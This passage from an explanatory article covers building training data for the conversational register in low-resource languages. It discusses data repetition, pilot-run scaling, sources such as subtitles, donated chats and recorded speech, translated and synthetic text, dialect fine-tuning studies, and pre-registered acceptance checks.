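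Repeating chats probably does not make a model much worse at news if chats make up 10% of the training run. When Jha and colleagues repeated code but not web text, loss on web text rose only if code filled at least half of the run. Li's team likewise saw little change in loss on news when they replaced unique mathematics with repeated mathematics.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which repeated documents took up 10% of the computing budget. At the most damaging repeat count, a model with 344 million parameters did no better than one trained without repeats on 67% of the budget. A moderate amount of text repeated a moderate number of times did more damage than a large amount repeated a few times or a small amount repeated many times. The repeated documents came from a corpus with plenty of other educational text, so they added nothing the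 model lacked. Scarce conversational text does add something new, so repeating it may be worthwhile despite the damage.

Four passes is a cautious default, and builders have good reason to try six or seven with an ordinary model. With a mixture-of-experts model, however, four is already near the point where problems began.

### Piloting a mix on a small budget

A small trial run can be badly misleading about the effects of repetition. Suppose the builder tests the 10% mix on 6.25 billion tokens, a sixteenth of the full run. The trial needs 625 million tokens of conversation, and 1.5 billion exist, so nothing repeats and the mix looks excellent. The harm from repetition appears only in the full run, which needs 10 billion tokens of conversation.

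In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) address this by shrinking the scarce text along with the run. The builder in the example would use only 94 million tokens of conversation in the trial, so the model would see each one 6.7 times, as in the full run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a scarce set of Wikipedia articles, a single set of adjusted trials at this scale came within 10 percentage points of the best mix. Unadjusted trials of the same length missed it by 85 points. The method was less reliable for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, where one set of adjusted trials was off by 55 points.

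Zhou and colleagues judged each mix only by its loss on the scarce text. A builder who does the same with chats will tend to choose a mix with too much conversation, so the trial should also measure loss on news.

It may be better to loosen the definition of conversation than to train repeatedly on a narrow selection. Sedova's team compared text from the top 1% of a quality ranking with text from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the broader selection had a loss of 2.33 (a perplexity of about 10), and the model trained on the narrower one had a loss of 2.80 (about 16). By analogy, a dataset builder could lower the register classifier's threshold for discussion, or admit chatty blogs and readers' comments. Some of the extra documents would be mislabelled, so a speaker of the language should read a sample first.

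A builder also has to decide what fills the rest of the training run, and for a small language, English may be a better choice than more news. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) held the text in 29 other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the total. Loss in the other languages hardly changed. When they kept the total fixed, so that English displaced the other languages, loss in those languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. But they did not measure style, and more English could make sentences in the other languages sound more like English.

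### Forums, books and subtitles

Forum threads are usually the easiest new source to add because the pages may already be in the crawl. A better extraction program and a lower minimum length for known forum sites would recover many lost replies and short threads. The recovered text would still be talk between strangers, often about computers, cars or illness.

Books widen vocabulary, as they did in the Pashto corpus, and fiction made the Norwegian model's writing more varied. But dialogue in novels is tidier than real speech, and old books may teach a model forms that only elderly people still use. Most recent books are under copyright, so a builder needs permission or a legal exception to use them.

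Film subtitles come closer to spoken vocabulary. The 2018 release of OpenSubtitles, a public collection, has about 22 billion tokens in 62 languages. But subtitlers shorten speech so viewers can read it in time, and they leave out most hesitations. In many languages, nearly all the subtitles are translations, mostly of American films. A model could learn translated film dialogue in Finnish from them without learning how Finns talk about everyday matters, such as arranging to pick up a child from school.

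Private messages would be the best match, but they raise the hardest objection, which is privacy. Someone who donates a chat also donates the other person's half of it, so everyone in the chat has to agree. The builder must remove names, addresses and phone numbers, and even then a small community may recognise a speaker. Repeating the chats during training adds to the risk. In the experiments by Jha's team, loss on the training text fell almost to zero when the text was repeated very many times, a sign that the models had memorised it. A builder with a small set of private chats should repeat it less than public text, even if more passes would improve the model.

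### Recording and paying speakers

Commissioned text and recordings avoid much of the consent problem because the speakers know what they are contributing to.

African Next Voices, which published its first results in 2025, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The recordings cover everyday situations in farming, health and education. IndicVoices, a 2024 dataset from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, has 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 speakers of 22 Indian languages. Only 17% of it is conversation, while 74% is people speaking freely in answer to a prompt and 9% is reading aloud.

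If an hour of speech yields 8,000 words, a full transcript of African Next Voices would have 72 million words, or an average of 4 million per language. The conversations in IndicVoices would come to about 57 hours, or 450,000 words, per language. The run in the worked example needs over a billion words. Projects of this size can't change the balance of a large pretraining corpus by themselves, but they are big enough for fine-tuning and more than big enough for a test set.

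Small amounts can still matter in a very small language, as the improvement in translating spoken Nheengatu suggests.

Recorded speech is skewed too, because people who know that a microphone is on may speak more carefully, and they stick to the topic they are asked about, such as crops. Transcribers also have to choose a spelling, which the model will then reproduce. Paying speakers to type may be more useful for a model that writes messages. Two friends could plan a real outing by text and share the thread, which would include turn-taking, misunderstandings and corrections that a single speaker answering a prompt doesn't produce.

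### Translated and generated text

Machine translation can supply billions of tokens in a language that has few. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of English web pages with high educational scores, into nine languages. They used a fairly small model that translated one sentence at a time. With the English originals, the corpus came to 1.7 trillion tokens.

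A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this corpus averaged 44.4% on Swahili reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.2% for a Gemma model twice its size. In Welsh it scored 38.7%, ahead of a larger model built for British languages. On tests of the languages themselves it did badly. Wang and colleagues then trained it further on 90 billion tokens, half of them from ordinary web pages in the ten languages:

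| Test | Translated text only | After adding real web text | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French grammar | 67.2% | 73.1% | 79.8% |
| French vocabulary | 63.0% | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Standard Indonesian | 49.6% | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| Colloquial Jakarta Indonesian | 48.1% | 55.5% | 58.9% |

In the Indonesian test, the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects in situations from local life, so guessing would score 50%. After more than a trillion tokens of training, the model scored at about that level. Training on about 45 billion tokens of real web text, under 3% of the total, made up much of the shortfall. The gain was somewhat larger for standard Indonesian than for colloquial Indonesian, as one would expect from web text, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Wang's team did not train a comparison model on another 90 billion tokens of translated text,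 so some of the gain could come from longer training.

Smaller experiments agree that translation works better as a start than as a substitute. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) compares models trained on native text, on translated text, and on translated text followed by native text. For the largest models, the accuracies were:

| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
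| Native only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translated only | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translated, then native | 54.5% | 72.8% |

Native text alone was best in Indonesian, while the combination was slightly better in Tamil.

The faults of translated text are also systematic. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes small models trained on English translated from 24 languages. They had higher perplexity on native English and were worse at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Models predicted each other's training text better when their source languages were similar, so each source language evidently leaves its own traces in the translation.

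For the everyday register, the choice of source text matters at least as much as the choice of translator. A Swahili translation of FineWeb-Edu is still a corpus of educational pages. Developers could translate English forum threads instead, but the result would be Swahili conversations about American landlords and tax forms, with phrasing carried over from English.

A language model can invent the conversations directly, without using the source text. But this risks teaching the new model the fault it is supposed to correct, since the models that Nieth and colleagues tested wrote dialogue that was less conversational than people's. Speakers need to judge the generated chats blind, as they do the final model, before anyone trains on them.

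### Fine-tuning on a small set

Fine-tuning needs far less text than pretraining. Developers often use LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the work can be done on one or two graphics cards.

Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, fine-tuned the Saudi model ALLaM-7B on 5,466 synthetic instructions and answers, split evenly between the Hijazi and Najdi dialects. The share of output in Saudi dialect rose from 48% to 84%, and the share that slipped into standard Arabic fell from 33% to 6%. The best version's training examples were labeled by dialect. Such a large change from so few examples suggests that the model had already learned much of the dialect and needed training in when to use it. A model trained without these dialect forms would probably gain much less.

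A synthetic answer in Hijazi may still be built like an encyclopedia entry, though. Barmandah did not release the dataset, so outsiders can't check.

A builder who looks only for chattiness will miss users who want formal prose. In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, Shuvo, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe BLADE, a Bengali dataset of 4,196 pairs of requests and responses, which they collected mainly because small models wrote unusable letters of application. Bengali has a formal word for "you", *apni*, and an informal one, *tumi*, each with its own verb forms, and it is embarrassing to switch between them in a letter to a headmaster.

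The team took 1,972 examples from school textbooks and 1,382 from educational websites, and wrote 842 themselves. They fine-tuned four small models on 80% of the pairs. Three native speakers then rated 100 texts without knowing which model had written them, on layout, fluency and consistent use of the honorific forms:

| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Speakers' rating before, out of 5 | Speakers' rating after, out of 5 |
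|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 0.8 | 17.7 | 2.13 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 15.3 | 2.21 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.9 | 16.3 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 1.2 | 7.2 | 1.80 | 4.61 |

The improvement is too large to be chance, but it is less clear what the models learned. The test examples come from the same textbooks and websites as the training examples, and applications for leave are very similar to one another, so a model could score well by learning the template. The speakers also rated TigerLLM almost as highly as the others even though its BLEU score was less than half of theirs, which suggests that the ratings were too close to the maximum to distinguish the models.

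Shuvo and colleagues also tested five larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without a description of the required layout. The description alone raised the average rating for layout from 1.85 to 4.20 and for honorifics from 2.15 to 3.50.

Shuvo's team acknowledge that BLADE leans towards formal Bengali because informal and dialectal sources were harder to get, and that their models may not do well in informal conversation. Of BLADE's 2,008 topics, 1,221 are for applications and only 170 are for dialogues marked as informal. A model fine-tuned on BLADE might therefore address a user's little brother with the formal *apni*. Nobody has reported testing this, but it would be easy to ask a model for twenty messages to a younger sibling and count how often it uses *apni* rather than a less formal pronoun.

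### Acceptance checks

Researchers often don't properly compare a remedy with doing nothing. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that only 52% presented and compared results for a method of overcoming data shortages. The studies also used such different measures that their results are hard to compare with one another.

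A builder can avoid this by fixing the tests, and the results that would count as failure, before changing the mix:

1. **Set aside the test texts.** Hold back chats and news from people and sites that supply no training text, and remove near-copies from the corpus. Otherwise a repeated document could end up in both.
2. **Test the everyday register.** Measure perplexity on the chats, count a few informative forms in the model's own messages, and have speakers compare messages from the old and new models without knowing which is which.
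3. **Test the formal register in the same way.** Use news reports and letters, and include the honorifics or verb forms that a careless writer would get wrong.
4. **Test the choice between them.** Give some prompts that name the register and some that only describe the situation, such as a note to a landlord or a reply to a cousin.
5. **Look for memorised messages.** Give the model the openings of donated chats and check whether it continues them word for word.
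6. **Run the usual benchmarks**, with a limit on how far they may fall.

For the third check, 100 judgements may be too few. If speakers compare 100 pairs of letters and prefer the new model's letter in 50, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 60%, so the new letters could be clearly worse. If they prefer it in 200 of 400 pairs, the interval runs from about 45 to 55%, which is narrow enough if the builder has decided to tolerate a true preference as low as 45%.

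Here is an invented result for a model whose share of conversation went from 1.5% to 10%:

| Check | Old model | New model | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on chats | 60 | 41 | Below 50 | Pass |
| Speakers prefer the new messages | | 64% of 400 | Interval entirely above 50% | Pass |
| Perplexity on news | 20.0 | 20.4 | Below 21 | Pass |
| Speakers prefer the new letters | | 44% of 400 | Interval entirely above 45% | Fail |
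| Average benchmark score | 45.7% | 45.1% | Above 44.7% | Pass |
| Donated chats continued word for word | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 | 0 | Fail |

The new model predicts news almost as well as the old one but writes worse letters, a fault that perplexity alone would not have shown. The builder could cut conversation back to 6%, or keep it at 10% and add formal letters to the fine-tuning set. Because the model memorised three chats, the builder should also make fewer passes over the donated text and possibly remove those chats.

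The builder should repeat all six checks for each new mix. After many attempts, one mix will look best on the test texts partly by luck, so the builder should keep a second set of chats and letters unopened until the final choice.
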